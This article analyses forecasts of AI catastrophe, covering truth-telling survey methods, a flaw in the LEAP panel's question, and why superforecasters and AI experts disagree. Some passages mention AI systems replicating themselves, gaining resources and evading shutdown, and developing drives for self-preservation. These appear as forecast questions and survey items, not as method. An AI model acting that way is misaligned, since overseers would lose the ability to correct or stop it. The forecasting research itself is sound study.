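Suppose a survey asks 100 researchers whether the chance of AI takeover this century is above 10%. Forty say yes and predict that 50% of respondents will say yes. The other 60 say no and predict that 20% will say yes.

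| | People who say yes | People who say no |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 40% | 60% |
| Geometric mean of all predictions of that share | 29% | 66% |
| Points for the answer | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Points for the prediction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Total | 0.31 | −0.20 |

"Yes" scores better even though most people said no, because 40% is well above the predicted 29%.

The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, a habit that can also mislead them when they guess survey results. Someone whose true answer is "yes" expects "yes" to be fairly common, and expects those who disagree to underestimate how common it is. Someone whose true answer is "no" reasons the same way. Each therefore expects their true answer to be the surprisingly common one, which gives them a reason to answer honestly.

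Honesty is the best strategy only under certain conditions:

- The survey has so many respondents that one person's answer hardly changes the shares.
- Everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and updates them rationally on learning their own opinion.
- People with the same opinion make the same prediction about others, and people with different opinions make different predictions.
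- Everyone else is answering honestly.

Alignment researchers would probably violate the second and third of these. They come from groups with very different views, and many have seen earlier survey results. If everyone predicts the published result, their predictions no longer depend on their own opinions, as the method requires them to.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports several tests, most of which asked people whether they recognised brand names, scientific terms and similar items. A third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and people whose pay depended on their scores claimed to recognise fewer of them. This is good evidence that the method can discourage false claims, but the people in these tests knew whether they had recognised something. A researcher asked about AI takeover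 may sincerely give a wrong answer, and the Bayesian truth serum would pay them for it.

Choice-matching, a related method that Karger and colleagues describe, also asks people for their own answer and a prediction of the group's answers. Part of each person's reward depends on how accurately others who gave the same answer predicted the group's answers. This gives people a reason to answer truthfully if they expect those who share their opinion to predict best. Choice-matching therefore also relies on assumptions about what people believe about one another.

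### When a prediction about the panel became a probability

People can easily mistake a forecast of each other's answers for a forecast of the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid", the fastest of three scenarios, in which AI systems can surpass the best human minds and workers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported this as a 23% chance of that scenario, as did Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

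After a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), drew attention to the problem, the blogger titotal distinguished three questions:

- How likely is progress to be rapid?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey asked the third question, but a footnote in the report described the second, and the main text presented the responses as answers to the first.

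These questions have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of mostly choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of doing so if it isn't. The probability that "rapid" will be the most common choice is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%.

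The number can rise even if the panel doesn't lean towards "rapid". If the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not progress is rapid, the answer is still 28%, because when rapid progress is unlikely, the panel is more likely to label slower progress "rapid" by mistake than to miss rapid progress.

The best answer to the survey's actual question also depends on the scoring rule. In titotal's example, 49 of the panel's 57 members would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and about 11 would if it were not. Under squared-error scoring, which the institute uses, the best answer is the average of these two numbers weighted by their probabilities, or about 20 people (35% of the panel). If the score depended on the size of the error rather than its square, the best answer would be the more likely number, 11 people (about 19%). An expert with the same belief throughout could therefore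 correctly answer 23%, 36%, 35% or 19%, depending on the question and the scoring.

Few panellists probably did this arithmetic. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. So some of the answers may actually have been probabilities of rapid progress. Correcting the report's wording could not fully fix the result, because nobody knows how many answers were affected.

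The institute's researchers corrected the wording but defended asking people to predict the panel's votes. Experts in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the votes, so the institute can check who predicted them well. Ezra Karger, who helps run the panel, also argued that the group deserves more trust than any one member. He gave the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his peers will say gives a more useful answer, which the institute can reward for accuracy. Karger added that other evidence supported each of the report's five main findings.

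titotal accepted the need for some questions with checkable answers, and agreed that the error did not undermine the whole report. But one answer can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. If someone says there is a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid", they may think rapid progress is a coin toss and trust the panel to recognise it. They may also be sure that progress will be slow, and think the panel chooses at random.

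Under the proposed remedy, experts would first give their own probability for each scenario. They would then estimate the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that will recognise it if it happens. The institute could score the last two answers in 2030, and the first would show what experts believe about AI.

The institute's later surveys have only partly followed this advice. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice, and told respondents to allow for disagreement among the experts. The question is clearer than the original, but the paper still describes the answers as probabilities that each scenario will occur. Respondents also saw the earlier panel's average answers, which may have pulled their own answers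 towards those averages.

In spring 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Asking about a majority avoids confusing a share of people with a probability. But the experts' answers reflect how likely they think AGI is only if they trust the panel to recognise it.

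A tournament on extinction could use the same remedy by asking people for their own probability and a prediction of the other group's median, and paying them only for the accuracy of the prediction. It would still rely on people to report their own probability honestly. But a researcher who believed the probability was 30% and expected the other group's median to be 2% could report both numbers without reducing their payment.

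## Why do superforecasters and AI experts give different numbers?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which offered superforecasters and experts prizes for persuasive arguments. Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Researchers have since investigated possible reasons for the gap, including ignorance of the arguments, different expectations of how fast AI will progress, and how organisers choose experts.

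### The tournament's design and results

The tournament had 169 participants. Williams, who wrote up its results on biological risks with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute's post on AI, written with Hadshar, swaps these numbers, which must be a mistake because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. The organisers found experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

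The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote their reasons. Later they joined teams, debated, and revised their forecasts. Each team also wrote a shared page with the strongest arguments for its median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower ones, and the main points in dispute. Some prizes went to people whose written reasons made other participants' forecasts more accurate. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say.

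The any-cause results in this table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the AI results come from Hadshar. A "catastrophe" kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Event | Deadline | Median superforecaster | Median expert | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
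| Catastrophe from any cause | 2100 | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| AI extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| AI extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| AI extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The two groups' estimates are closer for later deadlines, which suggests that they disagree partly about when AI becomes dangerous. But the 200-fold gap for 2030 compares two tiny probabilities, and the tiny probabilities people give change enormously with the answer format.

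The two groups disagree mostly about whether an AI catastrophe will happen, and much less about whether one would lead to extinction. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives a rough chance that an AI catastrophe by 2100 would lead to extinction, which is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts. For nuclear war, the superforecasters' medians imply only about a 2% chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI one, but considered AI the greater extinction risk.

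The groups also agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### Why argument moved so few people

Several participants blamed the tournament's conditions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes at length from the account of Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and wanted to focus on a few, such as when unaligned AGI would become dangerous. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone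 who doubted that AI could ever understand causality, but who came to think the problem might be solvable after McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Another participant, whose team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, recalled usually waiting more than a week for teammates' feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details of the question. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

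The two groups remained apart even though each had some reason to move toward the other's forecast. An AI expert at 12% who learned that dozens of people with excellent records said 2% had some reason to come down, and the superforecasters had a similar reason to go up. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this stalemate would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence as ideal reasoners. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, since they were unlikely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

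That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits the forecasts of someone who sincerely expects AI to stay fairly harmless until 2030 and become dangerous later. The sceptics were just as safe from embarrassment, so the same mechanism could have made their forecasts too low.

### The people who predicted others best

Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower risks. The table shows their medians for AI extinction by 2100.

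| Group | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% (88 people) | 0.088% (16 people) |
| AI experts | 3% (29 people) | 0.24% (5 people) |

The superforecasters were better than the AI experts at predicting people, which is a reason to trust the lower numbers if that skill goes with skill at predicting the world. Hadshar considers that link plausible but unproven. The superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may know each other's habits. The best fifth of the AI experts was also only five people.

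Low estimates could go with high scores even if the people who gave them had no better judgement. Suppose the median of everyone else's answers is 3%, and each forecaster's guess at it is pulled a fifth of the way towards their own belief. Someone who believes 50% will guess 12.4% and miss by more than nine points. Someone who believes 0.1% will guess 2.4% and miss by about half a point. Both have the same bias, but the worried forecaster gets a far worse score. Nor have the tournament's short-range questions settled whom to trust, because accuracy on them had no clear relation to people's long-range estimates of risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

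### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group, using an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants they recruited. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the probability of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had suggested many of them.

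The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent a median of 31. They debated on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where the organisers asked each person to summarise the other's view.

They were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined much more narrowly than usual. The only outcomes that counted were extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left a billion people alive in a rich economy would not count, even if humans never regained control.

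| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and nearly all of that came from the concerned group. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six attributed this to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI since the release of GPT-4. A fourth had moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover, which the definition of catastrophe excluded. So the debate itself probably closed less than a fifth of the gap.

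The narrow definition does not account for the disagreement. When the organisers asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two groups' medians were still far apart, at 32% and 1%.

In a survey afterwards, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own leading argument was the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Missing the concerned group's argument would matter, because an estimate can change enormously depending on whether someone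 starts from the conditions for survival or for extinction.

### What would change their minds?

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 might change someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. The organisers chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for longer ones. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The organisers used those two numbers to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "no".

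They then ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much someone expects their forecast to improve when they learn the answer. If p is the person's current probability of catastrophe U, and C is a "yes" to the question, the value is

P(C) × D(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C)),

where D(x) = x log(x/p) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

D(x) is zero if the answer leaves the probability at p, and it grows as the new probability x moves away from p. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% probability. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will show by 2030 that they can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. If they do, she will raise her probability of catastrophe to 28%, and if they don't, she will lower it to 15.7%. By this measure, learning the answer is worth about 2% as much to her as learning whether the catastrophe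 will happen, which would still make it one of the better questions in the study.

The table gives the group medians for some of the questions.

| Question, by 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned / sceptics | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers find that AI can replicate itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
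| Three of five named alignment researchers say their probability of catastrophe has halved | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
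| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The two groups expected very different things to happen by 2030, but many of those things would hardly affect their estimates of catastrophe. The question about US testing rules is the clearest example. The question about independent testers was one of the best for bringing the groups together. Learning its answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The sceptics would become more worried if testers found these abilities, and the concerned group would relax a little if years passed without such a finding.

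The sceptics' low starting point limits how much they can expect their estimates to rise. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to it ever reaching 1%. But even the most alarming events they considered would raise their median only to between 1% and 1.5%. These included an AI system interfering in a democratic election on its own initiative, and two disasters in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. Nobody asked them what they would believe if several such events happened together.

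The ten-minute and longer forecasts also sometimes disagreed. On the question about two growing disasters, the concerned group's median rose to 37% if the answer was "yes" in the ten-minute version, but fell to 17% in the longer one. Either answer is defensible, since such disasters would show that AI was dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting. Still, the reversal is a reason to treat these conditional estimates as rough.

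Participants in the 2023 project didn't expect achievements in mathematics to change their forecasts much either. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the sceptics' median would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group's would be 20% instead of about 24%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. If the 2023 participants predicted their own reactions correctly, such surprises should do almost nothing to settle their dispute.

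The most informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. If alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned group would be greatly reassured, but the median sceptic's view would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because people would take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new evidence than because they simply follow their peers.

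### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to at least one of three outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half of humanity, or a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview about both projects, Karger concludes that both groups are concerned about AI but disagree strongly about the timing.

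That is probably part of the explanation, but the new question also added outcomes that humanity could survive, as well as extending the deadline by more than nine centuries. A sceptic who expected AI to make people miserable in 2800 could contribute to the 30% without being more worried about extinction. To separate the two effects, the organisers would have needed to ask about the same narrow catastrophe over a thousand years.

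Both groups expected AI to surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need great physical capabilities to do serious harm, and that many less common tasks would still require people.

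### Is the disagreement about speed or danger?

If superforecasters were less worried only because they expected slower AI progress, the two groups should give the same numbers when they assume the same progress. The institute tested this in a survey after the 2022 tournament. The table includes only people who answered that survey, so its first row differs slightly from the results for all participants.

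| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2 |

Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 reduces the gap from ninefold to sixfold, and allowing another century reduces it to about twofold. This suggests that the groups disagree less about when AGI will arrive than about how soon afterwards it could destroy humanity. The comparison is loose, because the second and third questions didn't specify that AI had to be the cause. Read literally, the superforecasters' 1% is no higher than their median for extinction from all causes without assuming AGI.

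The most recent figures come from a May and June 2026 survey of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
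| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

By the experts' own conditional estimates, disagreement about the speed of AI progress up to 2030 could therefore produce at most a fivefold difference in probability, and only if one person were certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' probability of catastrophe was nearly six times the superforecasters'. Yet the two groups were far from those extremes, and they gave similar forecasts for how AI would perform on three standard tests in 2030. Disagreement about speed may matter more if it extends to the decades after 2030, which these scenarios leave open.

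The institute's report doesn't give a superforecaster median for this catastrophe, so the 2% and 10% have no direct 2026 counterpart. It does give one for a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put that at 70%, experts at 62% and the public at 35%. Superforecasters therefore seem to doubt the most extreme outcomes rather than harm from AI in general.

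Such caution is often sensible because most dramatic predictions fail, and forecasters who start from how often similar events have happened usually do well. This approach is harder to apply to an event with no close precedent. Several sceptics in the 2023 project also didn't find their low numbers reassuring, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Who counts as an expert?

About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Existential risk is a central concern of that movement, and the organisers had recruited partly through its forum. So the expert median probably reflects the views of people drawn to the study of catastrophe more than those of AI researchers in general.

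LEAP's panel is broader. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. In 2026 the panel's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, even when assuming rapid progress. The tournament's AI experts put it at 12% without that assumption.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference might be. *Introducing LEAP* gives 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. Those figures are predictions of the panel's votes, but the calculation treats them as probabilities. It also assumes that moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress and no more dangerous than rapid progress. The overall chance of catastrophe is then between about 4% and 8%. That is two to four times the tournament superforecasters' 2.13%, whereas the tournament experts' figure was nearly six times as high as the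 superforecasters'. The surveys were four years apart, and superforecasters may have become more worried since 2022. Even so, the choice of experts could easily account for a large part of the gap.

The experts also disagree among themselves. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in LEAP forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

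One reader of the tournament's results suggested that personality might also contribute to the difference. Forecasting tournaments are familiar to superforecasters but a strange commitment for a busy academic, so the academics who join and stay to the end may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world. The high dropout rate among experts is consistent with this suggestion, but nobody measured the participants' personalities.

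### Would learning the arguments make people worry?

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is the best-known evidence that people dismiss AI risk because they don't know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 answered. About two thirds were academics, and only 9% were safety researchers.

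Field describes two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Field inferred these outlooks from correlations between answers, so they are better understood as two ends of a range than as separate camps. Many respondents seem to be in between. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

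Respondents who knew less about AI safety worried less. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (keeping control of systems that become more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, or had heard only the name.

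Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which means it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Safety researchers alone could have produced much of this correlation. They know the term from their work, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

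Field's survey included an experiment that could help separate cause from effect. Respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes. The experiment could have detected only a very large effect, so it is weak evidence of what a month of study would do.

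The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration studied the subject for much longer. Before the debates, the organisers asked them to read a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI might make this the most important century. Most of them also questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Their median then rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This is strong evidence that someone can know the arguments well and remain unconvinced, but weaker evidence about how other people would respond, because the organisers had chosen people who were still below 1% after months of discussion in the tournament. A machine-learning researcher who has never met the arguments might react differently.

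### Starting assumptions and the burden of proof

Some of the disagreement has little to do with AI. In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear war and biological risks. The gap between experts and superforecasters was widest for AI in percentage points, but not in relative terms. Nuclear experts put the probability of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Seven experts on biological risk put the probability of extinction from pathogens at 1.01%, more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. The experts may see the world as more fragile than superforecasters do, or people who see it that way may be more likely to become experts on catastrophe.

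In the 2023 project, the two sides also drew on different historical patterns. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to go extinct rapidly. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. We can't tell from the historical record which comparison is right for AI.

They also disagreed about how far to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary thought this followed from their positions, because people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, while their opponents can point out that it never has. Another reader accepted this but didn't think it helped the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when a position requires them. This reader took the failure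 to persuade people with good forecasting records as strong evidence that the argument isn't good enough, and suspected that AI safety researchers were more prone to bias than superforecasters, because the researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

This is a serious argument for lowering the concerned group's numbers, but the sceptics also have to justify predicting something unprecedented. They gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, yet their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force in the world was 350 years later. No species has ever stayed in charge for centuries alongside something much better at thinking.

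## Does accuracy on nearer questions show whose numbers to trust?

Some of the questions in the 2022 tournament had deadlines two or three years away. If one group had forecast those much better than the other, its estimates of long-range risk might deserve more weight. This inference assumes that whatever made the group better at near questions also makes it better at distant ones.

Track records have proved useful in other fields. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored a tournament which showed that systematic scoring could identify unusually accurate forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends similar tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but calls extending such methods to long-range questions an open problem.

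### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the forecasts with the outcomes.

Superforecasters did about as well as experts answering questions in their own fields. The tournament's most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

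Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities the groups gave to results AI systems later achieved, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
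| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each achievement two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, multiplying those ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models probably explains all four results, and if they are counted as a single surprise, the odds fall to only about 3 to 1.

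On climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did and were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The AI experts may have understood their subject better than the superforecasters did, or specialists may generally expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress fast.

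Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so anyone who habitually expects the world to carry on as before would have scored well. Such scores are little guide to who is right about AI catastrophe, because that dispute is about whether this century will break from the past.

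The institute found no link between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. However, a study of this size could easily miss a real link, because scores on 38 questions depend a lot on luck. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores, and the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.3, the measured correlation would be about 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25). A study of 169 people would fail to distinguish that from zero about half the time.

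More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Most of the forecasters in a different survey were worried about AI. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its followers to forecast developments in 2025, and 421 people replied. Three quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform human workers at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. The research group Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

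| At the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
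| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These people forecast the tests quite well, so their worry about AI evidently didn't stop them from judging its progress accurately. But the survey can't show that worried people forecast better than sceptics, because few sceptics took part and Epoch AI did not publish scores by level of worry. Epoch AI did compare people who expected the all-round superior machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate; those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

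Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they had promised within six months generally took six to 18 months.

Todd's own forecasts were among those that missed. In 2025, as a member of the LEAP panel, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most other panellists predicted less, but the score reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes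 problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top forecasters had that summer put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem within the year at 5%.

Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This matters for risk because a catastrophe requires AI to do something drastic in the world, which high test scores don't guarantee. But AI revenue, which also measures what happens outside the laboratory, grew faster than both the AI Digest respondents and the superforecasters on LEAP predicted.

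Forecasters also may not always underestimate AI progress. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found no overall bias in either direction in a Metaculus forecasting tournament on AI progress. Todd thinks forecasters recently erred partly because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last. Forecasters who have since adopted the faster trend could overestimate progress if it slows.

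### Superforecasters have revised their expectations

The superforecasters on LEAP now expect AI to progress about as fast as the experts do. In Wave 8 of the panel's surveys (20 April to 11 May 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040. Panellists used a ten-point scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Although the averages rose, 11% of participants lowered their forecast by more than one level, compared with 15% who raised it by more than one.

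The median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, assuming that most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists.

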